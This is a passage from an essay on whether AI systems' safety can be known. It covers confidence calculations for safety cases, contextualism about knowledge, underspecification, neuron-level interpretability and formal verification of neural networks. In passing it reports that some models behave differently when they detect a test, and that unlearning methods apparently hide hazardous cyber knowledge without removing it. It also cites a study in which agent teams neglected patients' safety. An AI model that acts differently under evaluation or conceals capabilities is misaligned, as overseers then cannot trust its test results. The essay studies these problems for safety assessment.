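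The dispute over deduction has since narrowed. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for steps that are "as deductive as possible" and let authors mark an unfinished step with a placeholder premise to show that something is missing. Their later paper, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), also lets an assessor assign a confidence level to the inference itself. In one example, they combine 80% confidence in a subclaim, 90% in a condition on its use and 95% in the inference, which gives 68% confidence in the claim above. An author who prefers inductive steps could accept that calculation.

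### How doubts add up

The arithmetic that turned three premises at 95% into a conclusion at 85% has a severe effect in a long safety case. Define doubt as 100% minus confidence. The doubt about a claim is then at most the sum of the doubts about the subclaims that entail it, a bound Rushby takes from a theorem of probability logic. If a case has twenty subclaims, each held at 99% confidence, the doubt about the whole can be as high as 20%. It reaches 20% when no two subclaims could be false together, and it is still 18% when the subclaims are independent. To guarantee 90% confidence in the whole, the team would need 99.5% confidence in each of the twenty.

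The bound is always correct, but it can be too low to be useful. One example is the developer that promises to withdraw a model within a week of a new type of attack. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* puts confidence at 48% that the developer would detect the attack, 81% that it would then revise its safety case, and 56% that it would then take the system offline in time. The doubts add up to 115%, so the bound guarantees no confidence. Multiplying the three figures gives about 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby show that multiplication is exact here, because each figure assumes that the earlier stages succeeded.

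They no longer recommend either calculation for general use. Both lower confidence at every level of the argument, whatever its shape, although people often add a subclaim to make a conclusion safer. If tests leave 5% doubt that a program is free of unreachable code, and an analysis of the code leaves 10%, the two together leave only 0.5%, provided they are independent. With 90% confidence that the two methods are different enough, Bloomfield and Rushby's formula gives just under 90% confidence for the combination, which is less than the 95% from the tests alone. A second method's approval should not reduce trust in a program, so such a result is a reason to examine the formula's assumptions before using its output.

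These numbers may still help people compare parts of an argument or find its weakest subclaim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* adopted the method for such comparisons but expressed doubt that it could give an absolute probability for the top claim.

### Knowledge that depends on who is speaking

Chen begins with John, who reads expert reviews, studies crash-test results, test-drives several cars and buys a clunky-looking one with a good reputation. John says that at least he knows it is safe, and his friends agree. Jeanine, an engineer who designed part of the car's safety system, disagrees. She says that John has no idea how the system works, and that even she does not know the car is safe, because she designed only one component.

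According to contextualism, both can be right, because the truth of "John knows the car is safe" depends partly on the speaker's situation. Chen compares "know" with "flat". A driver who calls a motorway in Indiana flat is right by the standards of roads, even though it is not flat by the standards of laboratory glass. Similarly, the possibilities of error that a person must have ruled out to know something vary with the speaker. When John is speaking, these include a bad crash-test result, which his research has ruled out. When Jeanine is speaking, they also include unexpected interactions between her component and the rest of the car.

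Some philosophers, including Hawthorne and Stanley, hold the rival view that whether a person knows something depends on that person's own situation. Chen objects that this leads to an absurd result, in which John knows that the car is safe because he has ruled out the few possibilities relevant to him, but the engineer who helped design it does not.

The objection depends on why Jeanine's standard is higher. Chen attributes it to her job, which involves thinking about unlikely failures. Stanley's view concerns practical stakes, or what a person stands to lose by being wrong. John will drive his family in the car, so he may have more at stake than Jeanine. On Stanley's view, he needs better evidence than an idle observer, much as Rudner argued about scientific hypotheses. The stakes view therefore suits decisions about safety better than Chen allows, although it cannot make both John and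 Jeanine right about what Jeanine knows.

Contextualism also has a problem, because if John and Jeanine mean different things by "know", they seem to be talking past each other, yet anyone listening would say they disagree. Chen replies that they disagree about which standard people ought to use. Jeanine thinks the stricter standard is better when lives are at risk, and John could answer that the extra certainty is not worth what it would take to get. She might also think that John's research fails even by his own standard.

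The objection to Lewis's rules about what to ignore is more serious, and it applies to Chen's account too. *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem* points out that a nineteenth-century physicist might have thought it proper to ignore what quantum theory later established. If John ignores a fault that the car really has, changing the standard for "know" will not protect him.

One of Chen's own examples shows how much can depend on such a choice. An aircraft has three flight computers and can fly with any one of them. If each fails once in 1,000 flights and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion flights. If a fault in shared software causes the failures, all three fail together once in 1,000 flights. Giving each computer different software removes that danger but creates new interactions with the rest of the aircraft, which someone has to examine.

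Regulation matters on this account because it gives people a common standard. A manufacturer and a regulator agree on which failures the manufacturer has to rule out and how confident they need to be. This also helps buyers such as John, who cannot inspect a braking system but can rule out many faults if he knows that the car has passed federal safety rules. Chen warns that this works only if buyers have a fair idea of what the rules cover. A nurse who hears that a regulator has approved the ventilator system may wrongly assume that somebody tested it on patients like those on the ward.

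### Justified belief without truth

*Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem* supports its proposal to drop truth as a requirement for knowledge with a longer version of the stopped-clock story. Someone in a town square sees noon on the tower clock, then checks a shop clock that also shows noon. But one master clock may control both, and engineers may have paused it for maintenance. Further checks can strengthen or weaken the belief, but no narrator says what time it really is. The chapter concludes that if knowledge had to be true, nobody could affirm that even the best science is knowledge.

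A fallibilist can answer that people routinely affirm that something is true on evidence that does not guarantee it. If the hospital team's evidence is good enough to say "the system is acceptably safe", it is good enough to say "it is true that the system is acceptably safe", since the two sentences make the same claim. The chapter's argument rules out only infallible affirmation, which fallibilists do not claim to offer.

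The chapter also treats a belief that is true by luck as harmless, because a well-supported belief that turns out false is worse. That is fair for a person who reads a stopped clock once and happens to get the right time. But a hospital that files the wrong test report for a system that happens to be safe will probably use the same filing procedure for the next version, which may not be safe.

Risk researchers have reached a similar position through different reasoning. *The Epistemology of Risk* (Lindaas and Bakken, 2025) examines the view of Terje Aven, a leading risk researcher, that knowledge about risk is simply justified belief. The Society for Risk Analysis uses the same definition in its glossary. Aven reasons that analysts may have strong arguments that a system will not fail next year but cannot know for sure whether it will. This is a good point about predictions, but it is less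 persuasive about a claim that the risk of failure is below some limit, which may be true or false today.

Lindaas and Bakken think the view risks becoming circular. Most people would say that a regulator should prefer a well-justified belief to a guess because it is more likely to be true. Someone who has removed truth from the account seems able to say only that the belief is better justified, which doesn't explain why the regulator should prefer it.

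Lindaas and Bakken consider three ways to escape the circularity. One is Aven's proposal to tie justification to reliable processes. They answer that reliability is just one form of justification, so the circularity remains. They also note that philosophers developed reliabilism to strengthen the link between knowledge and truth. Aven's own definition of a reliable process, as one that "generally produces true beliefs", reintroduces truth.

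Another response is that some circular arguments are harmless, as a few philosophers hold when they use induction to defend induction. Lindaas and Bakken reply that nobody would adopt the rule "choose the best-justified belief" unless they already valued justification.

They prefer to give justification a different goal, such as solving problems or "empirical adequacy", which means fitting what people can observe. The first idea comes from Larry Laudan and the second from Bas van Fraassen, though Lindaas and Bakken swap the two names. Both goals have drawbacks. Solving problems is closer to know-how than to knowing that something is the case. A belief can fit every observation so far and still be false, so empirical adequacy offers little reassurance to a hospital whose clean record is short.

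*Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem* already contains a simpler solution, which is to drop truth only from the definition of "knowledge" and keep it as the goal of inquiry. A regulator can then prefer good evidence because it makes a true conclusion more likely. The circularity is a problem only for accounts that also give up truth as a goal.

### Where the differences are practical

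Much of the disagreement is about words. Three possible situations at the hospital show how much.

| Situation | If knowledge must be true | On Rushby's account | If knowledge need not be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence, safe system | The team knows. | The team has a well-justified belief. | The team knows. |
| Good evidence, unsafe system | The team does not know. | The belief seems well justified until someone finds a defeater. | The team knows until contrary evidence appears. |
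| Report on the wrong version, safe system | The team does not know. | The mix-up is a noetic defeater, so the case is unsound. | The team knows until someone notices the mix-up. |

Once the facts come out, everyone would tell the hospital to switch off the unsafe system and find the right report. The choice of words matters mainly afterwards, when an inquiry must decide whether the hospital knew.

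The accounts differ more in what they require of the people who write and read a safety case. Rushby's criterion gives authors the extra work of defending the completeness of the hazard list and looking for defeaters until they can think of no credible ones. Chen's account gives authors a reason to tell each audience which failures they have ruled out.

Neither account checks whether the person who approves a system understands the argument for it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a growing problem, because developers are under pressure to release AI systems quickly and AI can now write documents that look coherent even if no human understands them. The paper proposes that decision-makers should show that they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions,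 challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

Understanding, unlike knowledge, can include statements that are strictly false. Barrett and colleagues borrow the term "felicitous falsehoods" from the philosopher Catherine Elgin for simplifications that are true enough for the decision at hand. One example is the assumption that each of the ventilator system's recommendations carries the same risk. This is true enough for estimating how little one year without a death can show, but not for deciding whether to use the system on patients with lung disease.

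Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. The danger is that the agent might secretly work against its users. The researchers devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has taken them yet.

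## Features of AI systems that stand in the way of certainty

Kaas and Habli's second thesis is that certainty about the safety of AI-enabled systems would be impossible even if safety cases aimed for it. They give four reasons: no specification determines how these systems behave, nobody can fully describe the settings they work in, their inner workings are opaque, and their effects can spread very widely.

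### Behaviour that no specification fixes

Other learned systems, like the ventilator model, have no written specification to check them against. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that ISO 26262, a safety standard for car electronics, assumes that every component has a complete specification. But developers often choose machine learning because they cannot write one, for example for recognising pedestrians. The training set cannot replace a specification, because it covers only the examples in it, while a specification can cover infinitely many inputs.

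*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "semantic gap" for cases where the normal conditions for a complete specification are missing. An example in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) shows how hard the gap is to close. The intention is for a car to identify pedestrians. For the model, this becomes a requirement that every box it draws be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. Engineers can test that, but a model that drew no boxes would pass. They can add a limit on missed pedestrians, but then someone has to decide whether a cyclist pushing a bicycle or a child half hidden by a van counts as a pedestrian.

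Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, argue that semantic gaps arise partly because the system and its surroundings are complex, and partly because the system takes over decisions that used to depend on human intuition or ethical judgement, such as whether to wean a patient from a ventilator.

Kaas and Habli use the same term more broadly, for the distance between what developers intend and what the system does. A second source of that distance is that training can produce a model that differs from what the developers wanted in ways their tests do not reveal. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained groups of models by the same procedure, varying only the random numbers it used. The models in each group scored almost equally on ordinary test data but differed on harder tests. For example,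 the scores of models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs varied much more when the photographs came from a type of camera that was not in the training data. D'Amour and colleagues call such a procedure underspecified because it can produce many different models that perform about equally well on ordinary test data, and chance determines which one the developers get.

Suppose the hospital trained ten versions of its ventilator model and all ten scored 86%. Some might rely on the patient's breathing, and others on the habits of the Boston staff, such as reducing sedation before a planned extubation. The score would not show which kind the hospital had installed.

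Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a wider gap for large general-purpose models in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They note that developers train these models on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and find out afterwards what the models can do. This makes it harder to defend the premise that a list of hazards is complete, because the list would have to cover capabilities that nobody designed and that may not have been discovered yet.

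### Settings that nobody can fully describe

Rueß and Burton use "open context" to mean an environment that engineers cannot specify well enough to define the right behaviour for every set of conditions. Their main example is a car's automatic emergency brake. They call the brake safe if EB(S) ⊆ S, meaning that it always keeps the car within a set S of known safe states. The formula is exact but covers only the states engineers have identified. Traffic also produces situations nobody foresaw, and it changes over the years.

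Rueß and Burton distinguish difficulties caused by the task from those caused by the AI technique. An open context is a difficulty of the task. A human driver meets the same traffic as the emergency brake, and a doctor who weans patients off a ventilator without a model sees the same variety of patients. This reason for uncertainty is therefore less specific to AI than Kaas and Habli suggest. AI matters mainly because developers now automate tasks that engineers used to leave to people, sometimes with no one able to step in. The emergency brake has to act faster than a driver could, but a clinician can overrule the ventilator model.

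Kaas and Habli add a more distinctive feature, that the same AI system can serve many purposes. A safety case for one use may therefore provide little evidence about another, even if the model has not changed. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this problem by comparing one AI agent with a team of agents that all ran on the same model.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records to learn from. The researchers then ran the program on another 100 records, 28 of them from patients with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

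No program could catch 27 of the 28 cases and stay within budget, because catching that many would cost at least $1,445 per patient and the budget covered treatment for only 14 people. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and savings. The safety score was the percentage of sepsis cases that the program caught.

In the team version, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts and gave each part to a different coding agent. The researchers ran each version about 30 times with each of five Claude models. They also set a second task, which was to write a program that recommends news articles from a set where the popular articles were mostly misinformation. The program's safety score was the percentage of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

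| Model | Team's shortfall on the sepsis task (percentage points) | Team's shortfall on the news task (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

On average, the teams scored lower than the single agents in every case, but the size of the shortfall was hard to predict. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the smallest shortfall on the news task and the largest on the sepsis task. A developer who had tried it only on the news task would have had no warning of how large the shortfall on sepsis would be.

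Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in groups to leave a problem to someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams often kept to their own part of the work. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but only 4 points higher after the researchers allowed for those three behaviours. This does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap, since the researchers observed them and did not assign them. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, which could have been due to chance.

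The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety and have the manager write a safety document for everyone. On the sepsis task, this raised the teams' average score by 32 points, putting them above the single agents. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat.

The study is limited evidence about safety. It treats the single agent's choice as the standard, but a single agent's program could still miss too many cases. The two goals conflict by design, and all the models come from one company. Even so, a developer with evidence only about single agents should not claim that a team is safe. The operating context should include how the agents divide responsibility, along with the users and the procedures.

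A safety test may differ from ordinary use in a way that affects the result. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by more than 30 countries, some models behave differently when they detect a test. If an unsafe model of this kind is nearly as likely to pass as a safe one, a pass is almost no evidence that a model is safe.

### How far people can read a model's inner workings

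A clinician can see the ventilator model's 25 input facts and its prediction, but may not see why those facts led to that prediction. Kaas and Habli add that even someone who can inspect every connection in a neural network may not understand its logic. In late 2026, several researchers published evidence that networks are easier to understand than most people in the field had thought.

A neuron is a small unit in a network that computes a number, called an activation, and passes it on. It "fires" when its activation is strong. Many researchers gave up on interpreting single neurons because so many seemed to fire in response to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, a project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it examined, even by its most generous measure.

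In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this apparent disorder came mostly from weak tools and fixable flaws in older networks. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The new estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, and counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and between 2% and 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

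Other studies support the general picture. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that a model's computation can be described about as concisely with neurons as with the simpler parts that researchers train separate models to extract. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, wrote short descriptions of individual neurons in another Qwen model. A second model, given only a description, was 95% accurate at distinguishing random text from passages that made the neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

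These findings weaken the claim that neural networks are black boxes, and they could improve safety cases. For example, a hospital that could trace a model's advice to signs of weak breathing could cite both the model's good record and an explanation for it. But several things remain unknown.

The descriptions work best when a neuron fires strongly. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among most of the model's neurons, its average prediction error on ordinary text rose by only 2.9%. A weak activation could still matter for a rare input, such as an unusual patient, without changing the average much. The unexplained poles could matter too, since 2% of the poles in a network of a million neurons would be 40,000.

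The amount to read also grows with the size of the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and counted how many neurons each needed to keep its error within the same 2.9% margin. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed about 14,000 neurons for each token (a word or part of a word). The largest needed about 286,000, although that was a smaller share of its neurons.

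Understanding a model's parts may not be enough to predict what they do together. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, though those neurons were generally related to the fact. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) studied steering vectors, which are patterns researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. One vector produced four different behaviours when Hewitt applied it at four strengths. Two vectors that each worked for one task steered the model towards an unrelated third task when Hewitt added them together.

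Looking inside a model is often more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. A safety case that relied on such a model's failure to answer dangerous questions would have a serious defeater. But if a search of the neurons finds no hidden knowledge, the model may still contain some that the search missed.

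Much of this research uses open models, whose internals anyone can examine. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside AI companies knows whether the techniques work on models with unpublished designs. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its earlier goal of fully understanding how models work. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now prioritizes work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people may learn less from reading what the models write.

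Even a complete understanding of the ventilator model would not make the hospital certain that its system was safe, because the safety claim also covers the clinicians, the records and future patients, which are outside the network.

### Harm on a large scale

Developers can copy an AI system cheaply, and Kaas and Habli worry that one early design decision could affect patients all over the world. They also point out that many organisations build products on a few large "foundation models", so a fault in one model could spread to all the products based on it.

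Suppose that any newly built ventilator model has a 1% chance of a serious hidden fault. If 1,000 hospitals each built their own model, about ten would probably have such a fault. If they all used copies of one model, the expected number of faulty systems would still be ten, but there would be a 99% chance that none had a fault and a 1% chance that all had the same one and could fail at once.

Shared models can also change without the hospital's involvement. Lee and colleagues note that when an application depends on another company's model, that company may update it outside the application owner's control. The hospital could then have a safety case for a version it no longer runs.

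None of this makes knowledge of safety impossible. Rudner argued that people should demand more evidence when the possible harm is greater, but the size of the harm does not change how much evidence they have. Wide use of a model can also make rare harms easier to detect, if someone collects and compares the results. A hospital that makes 500 recommendations a year learns about rare harms slowly, but 1,000 such hospitals using the same model make 500,000 a year.

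Kaas and Habli also discuss extreme severity, but their argument about it fails. They say that people can have infallible knowledge of an AI system's safety in a trivial sense, because anyone who assumes that harm is almost certain, or that it would be severe enough, can conclude that using the system will certainly lead to harm. They place people who worry about human extinction among those who assume severe harm.

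If risk is likelihood multiplied by severity, as Kaas and Habli say it often is, an extremely severe outcome can make the risk unacceptable even when that outcome is very unlikely. Suppose the limit is one expected death per 10,000 uses, and a system might kill all eight billion people. If the chance of that is one in a billion per use, the expected toll is eight deaths per use, far above the limit. If the chance is one in a million billion, the expected toll is about 0.08 deaths per 10,000 uses, which is within the limit. People who worry about extinction can therefore argue that the system is too dangerous without claiming that extinction is certain, but they have to defend an estimate of its likelihood, and that estimate is as fallible as any other.

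### What AI adds to ordinary fallibility

The main objection to the second thesis is that nobody has infallible knowledge about bridges or aircraft either. In *"737-Cabriolet"*, the sociologist John Downer (2011) makes this point using Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, the Boeing 737 was flying over Hawaii at 24,000 feet when about 18 feet of its cabin roof tore away. A flight attendant was swept out and died. The pilots landed the plane on Maui.

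Boeing's engineers had planned for a tear in the fuselage. They expected reinforcing strips to stop it from spreading and to open a small flap that would let the pressure out safely. But the glue in one joint had failed, and many small fatigue cracks had grown along a row of rivets. The cracks joined up, and the strips did not stop the tear.

Official investigators blamed the airline's maintenance programme for failing to detect the damage. Downer argues that the accident also exposed a mistake in what engineers believed about how such fuselages fail. Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", one that happens because a belief about a technology was wrong, even though people had good reasons to hold it. Tests and theories always simplify the world, so engineers can make such accidents rarer but cannot eliminate them.

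If the safety of a Boeing 737 is also uncertain, the special features of AI cannot be the reason certainty is unattainable. Kaas and Habli call infallible knowledge of an AI system's safety impossible in some passages and only impossible in practice in others. They also allow that someone could, in principle, assess the likelihood and severity of the system's effects.

The stronger claim is true, but only because evidence about past patients cannot guarantee anything about future ones, a limit that has little to do with AI. The weaker claim suggests that better tools or more time might make certainty possible. Progress in reading neurons could make AI systems less opaque, but it would not remove that limit. The four grounds therefore add little to the case against certainty, which was already complete without them.

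These features help explain why fallible knowledge of an AI system's safety is often weaker than fallible knowledge of an aircraft's. Kaas and Habli make a similar point in passing when they write that the number of people an AI system can affect makes even fallible knowledge hard to establish. The other three features support that conclusion better.

Engineers have theories of metal and air that help them judge which test results will apply elsewhere. Their theory of how fuselages fail was incomplete in 1988, but the accident that year showed them what to look for in other ageing aircraft. Nobody has a comparable theory for large AI models. Srinivasan and colleagues could not use the results of one task to predict the shortfall on the other. A model that detects a test also may not behave as it would in use, whereas a bridge carries a test load in the same way as traffic of the same weight.

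Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common in highly innovative systems, because engineers have had less experience to reveal their mistakes. This applies to new bridge designs as well as new AI models. But an aircraft type may fly for decades with documented changes, while an AI company may replace a model within months.

In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) also treat the difference as a matter of degree. They identify gaps that engineers would have to close before autonomous AI systems could match the integrity of conventional safety-critical systems. They think a combination of new methods could reduce those gaps.

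AI-enabled systems also vary greatly. The ventilator model does one job, and a clinician can check its advice. If the hospital keeps using the same version and records what happens to patients, it could eventually know much more about that system's safety than a company knows about the safety of a new group of AI agents that writes and runs its own code.

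## What mathematical proof can establish about an AI system

Jia and colleagues tested the ventilator model on 231 admissions, and a claim about any other patient goes beyond that evidence. A proof, by contrast, can cover every input in an infinite set. Formal verification means proving that a program or neural network has a stated property, usually with software that searches for the proof. The result can be as certain as anything in mathematics, but it is about the network as a mathematical function, while a hospital's safety claim is about patients, staff and machines.

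### What a verified property guarantees

A verified property has the form "for every input in a set D, the output stays within stated bounds". Most commonly, D contains all inputs that differ only slightly from a chosen one, such as a photograph with any of its pixels made a little lighter or darker. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a network as robust around such a photograph if it gives every variant the same label, so a robust network can still be wrong about the photograph and all its variants.

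An invented network with two inputs is small enough to verify by hand. It scores a patient's readiness for extubation from breathing strength, x, and level of sedation, z, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It has two neurons:

a = max(0, x − z)

b = max(0, x + z − 1)

The score is a + b, and the system recommends extubation when the score is above 0.8. The hospital wants a proof that the system never recommends extubation for a patient with weak breathing (x of 0.5 or less), whatever the level of sedation.

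Interval bounds are the simplest method. At each step, the verifier calculates the lowest and highest values a quantity could have. Here x − z lies between −1 and 0.5, so a lies between 0 and 0.5. b has the same range, so the score lies between 0 and 1. This bound is correct but not useful, because 1 is above 0.8. It is loose because a reaches 0.5 only when sedation is 0, while b reaches 0.5 only when sedation is 1, and no patient has both. The verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the range of sedation in two and calculating again for each half.

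| Sedation | Range of a | Range of b | Range of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |

Every patient with weak breathing belongs in one of the last two rows, so the score never exceeds 0.5 for these patients. This proves that the property holds for all of them, which simulating a million patients could not have done.

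### How large a network verifiers can handle

Both neurons in the example are ReLUs, a type common in real networks that outputs either zero or a positive number that grows linearly with its input. A ReLU is easy to analyse in either state, but each additional neuron doubles the number of possible combinations of states. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as the main obstacle for verifiers that reason case by case.

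In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reduced the problem by splitting a neuron into its two cases only when the proof required it. Their program could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. They tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. Some checks took days, and others did not finish.

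*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that by July 2026 three programs could prove or disprove all 186 properties specified for these networks, with a limit of about two minutes for each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, so about a quarter of the properties that engineers had written for the prototype were false.

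| What the networks do | Parameters | Inputs | Questions settled by the best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft on turns | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Generate images of a vehicle at a given distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Sort small images into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

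The success rates are not typical of all networks, because the people who proposed the image-sorting questions had removed the easy ones. But the table shows that size is only part of the difficulty. A verifier can cut the ranges of five inputs into small pieces, as in the hand-worked example, but it would need far too many pieces for thousands of inputs.

The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters. Qwen3-32B, the open language model whose neurons Cammarata examined, has about 32 billion, more than 200 times as many. Also, no one would know what to prove about most of its answers.

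Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it may become less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe two networks with the same design, each trained to sort photographs into ten classes. The first had to withstand changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value. It labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66.0% would keep their correct labels under any such change. The second had to withstand changes of up to 8/255, and the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. A proof would probably not justify losing that much accuracy in a ventilator model.

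The networks that estimate the life of aircraft parts are a more encouraging precedent for the hospital, because the ventilator model is also a convolutional network that reads a series of measurements. Some of the properties specified for those networks concern monotonicity, which means that when an input changes, the output should move in the right direction. The hospital could ask for a proof that, other things being equal, a weaker result in a breathing trial never makes the model judge a patient more ready. This is much less than a full specification of readiness, but clinicians could agree on it.

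### What complexity theory rules out

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. An alleged counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and nobody knows a method that quickly solves every case of any of them.

The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables. One set of questions in the 2026 competition consists of 3-SAT problems rewritten as networks. Each input stands for a variable. The first output reaches 1 only if the inputs meet every condition, and the second rules out inputs other than 0 and 1. A verifier that can determine whether an acceptable input exists has solved the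 3-SAT problem, so a verifier that was fast on every network would be fast on every 3-SAT problem.

Many researchers used to assume something stronger, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve the hardest 3-SAT problems with n variables grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted it. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow explains that the new algorithm's exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, roughly as n log log n / √(log n). The hypothesis can therefore no longer support arguments that verification must take exponential time. NP-completeness never depended on it, and whether NP-complete problems have fast algorithms, the P versus NP question, remains open.

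The refutation will not speed up verifiers either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which no computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat existing solvers.

NP-completeness describes the worst cases, so a verifier could still settle every question about ACAS Xu in minutes. A developer can also choose a design that is easy to verify.

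People sometimes cite a different result, Rice's theorem of 1953, as evidence that nobody can verify AI. By this theorem, if some programs have a given behavioural property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, given any program P, one can write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, sends a harmful command. The new program is safe exactly when P never finishes. A procedure that could always tell whether a program is safe could therefore also tell whether any program will finish, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

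Rice's theorem does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe. For example, a program that prints "0" and stops never sends the harmful command. A verifier can avoid the theorem by sometimes answering "unknown", and a regulator can refuse to license any system that gets that answer. The problem does not arise for an ordinary ReLU network of fixed size, because the network always finishes after the same number of steps. An AI agent that writes and runs its own programs is closer to the case Rice described, but its developers could restrict it to programs that come with a proof of safety.

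### What the proof takes for granted

Rushby calls software correct if it does what its requirements state, and "perfect" if it also has the right requirements and behaves as expected on the actual machine, so that it never causes a safety failure. Formal verification usually establishes only correctness, and requirements can be badly wrong, as they were for the Boeing 737 MAX.

A set of questions about language in the 2026 competition shows how far a formal property can be from the intention behind it. A small network is meant to recognise certain sentences, such as medical questions to a chatbot, however people phrase them. The researchers who proposed the questions generated rewordings of each sentence, used a language model to convert them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around those lists. They asked verifiers to prove that the network classifies every point in the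 box correctly. But a patient may phrase a question in a way that falls outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

A proof also assumes that the system's inputs describe the world correctly. If a sensor reports that an approaching aircraft is two miles further away than it is, an ACAS Xu network may work exactly as proved and still give the wrong advice. The proof also does not cover whether the aircraft receiving the advice turns in time.

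Another assumption is that the program in use is the one that somebody analysed. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that a proof can establish how a program behaves on an abstract machine, but only observation can show how a physical machine behaves. Some computer scientists replied angrily that nobody in the field had claimed otherwise. Fetzer's distinction has since turned out to matter for neural networks even when the hardware works correctly.

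Verifiers usually analyse a network as if it calculated with exact numbers. But computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ equals 0 because rounding removes the 1, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 equals 1. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard (2020) used such rounding errors to find cases in which the guarantees of two verifiers were false.

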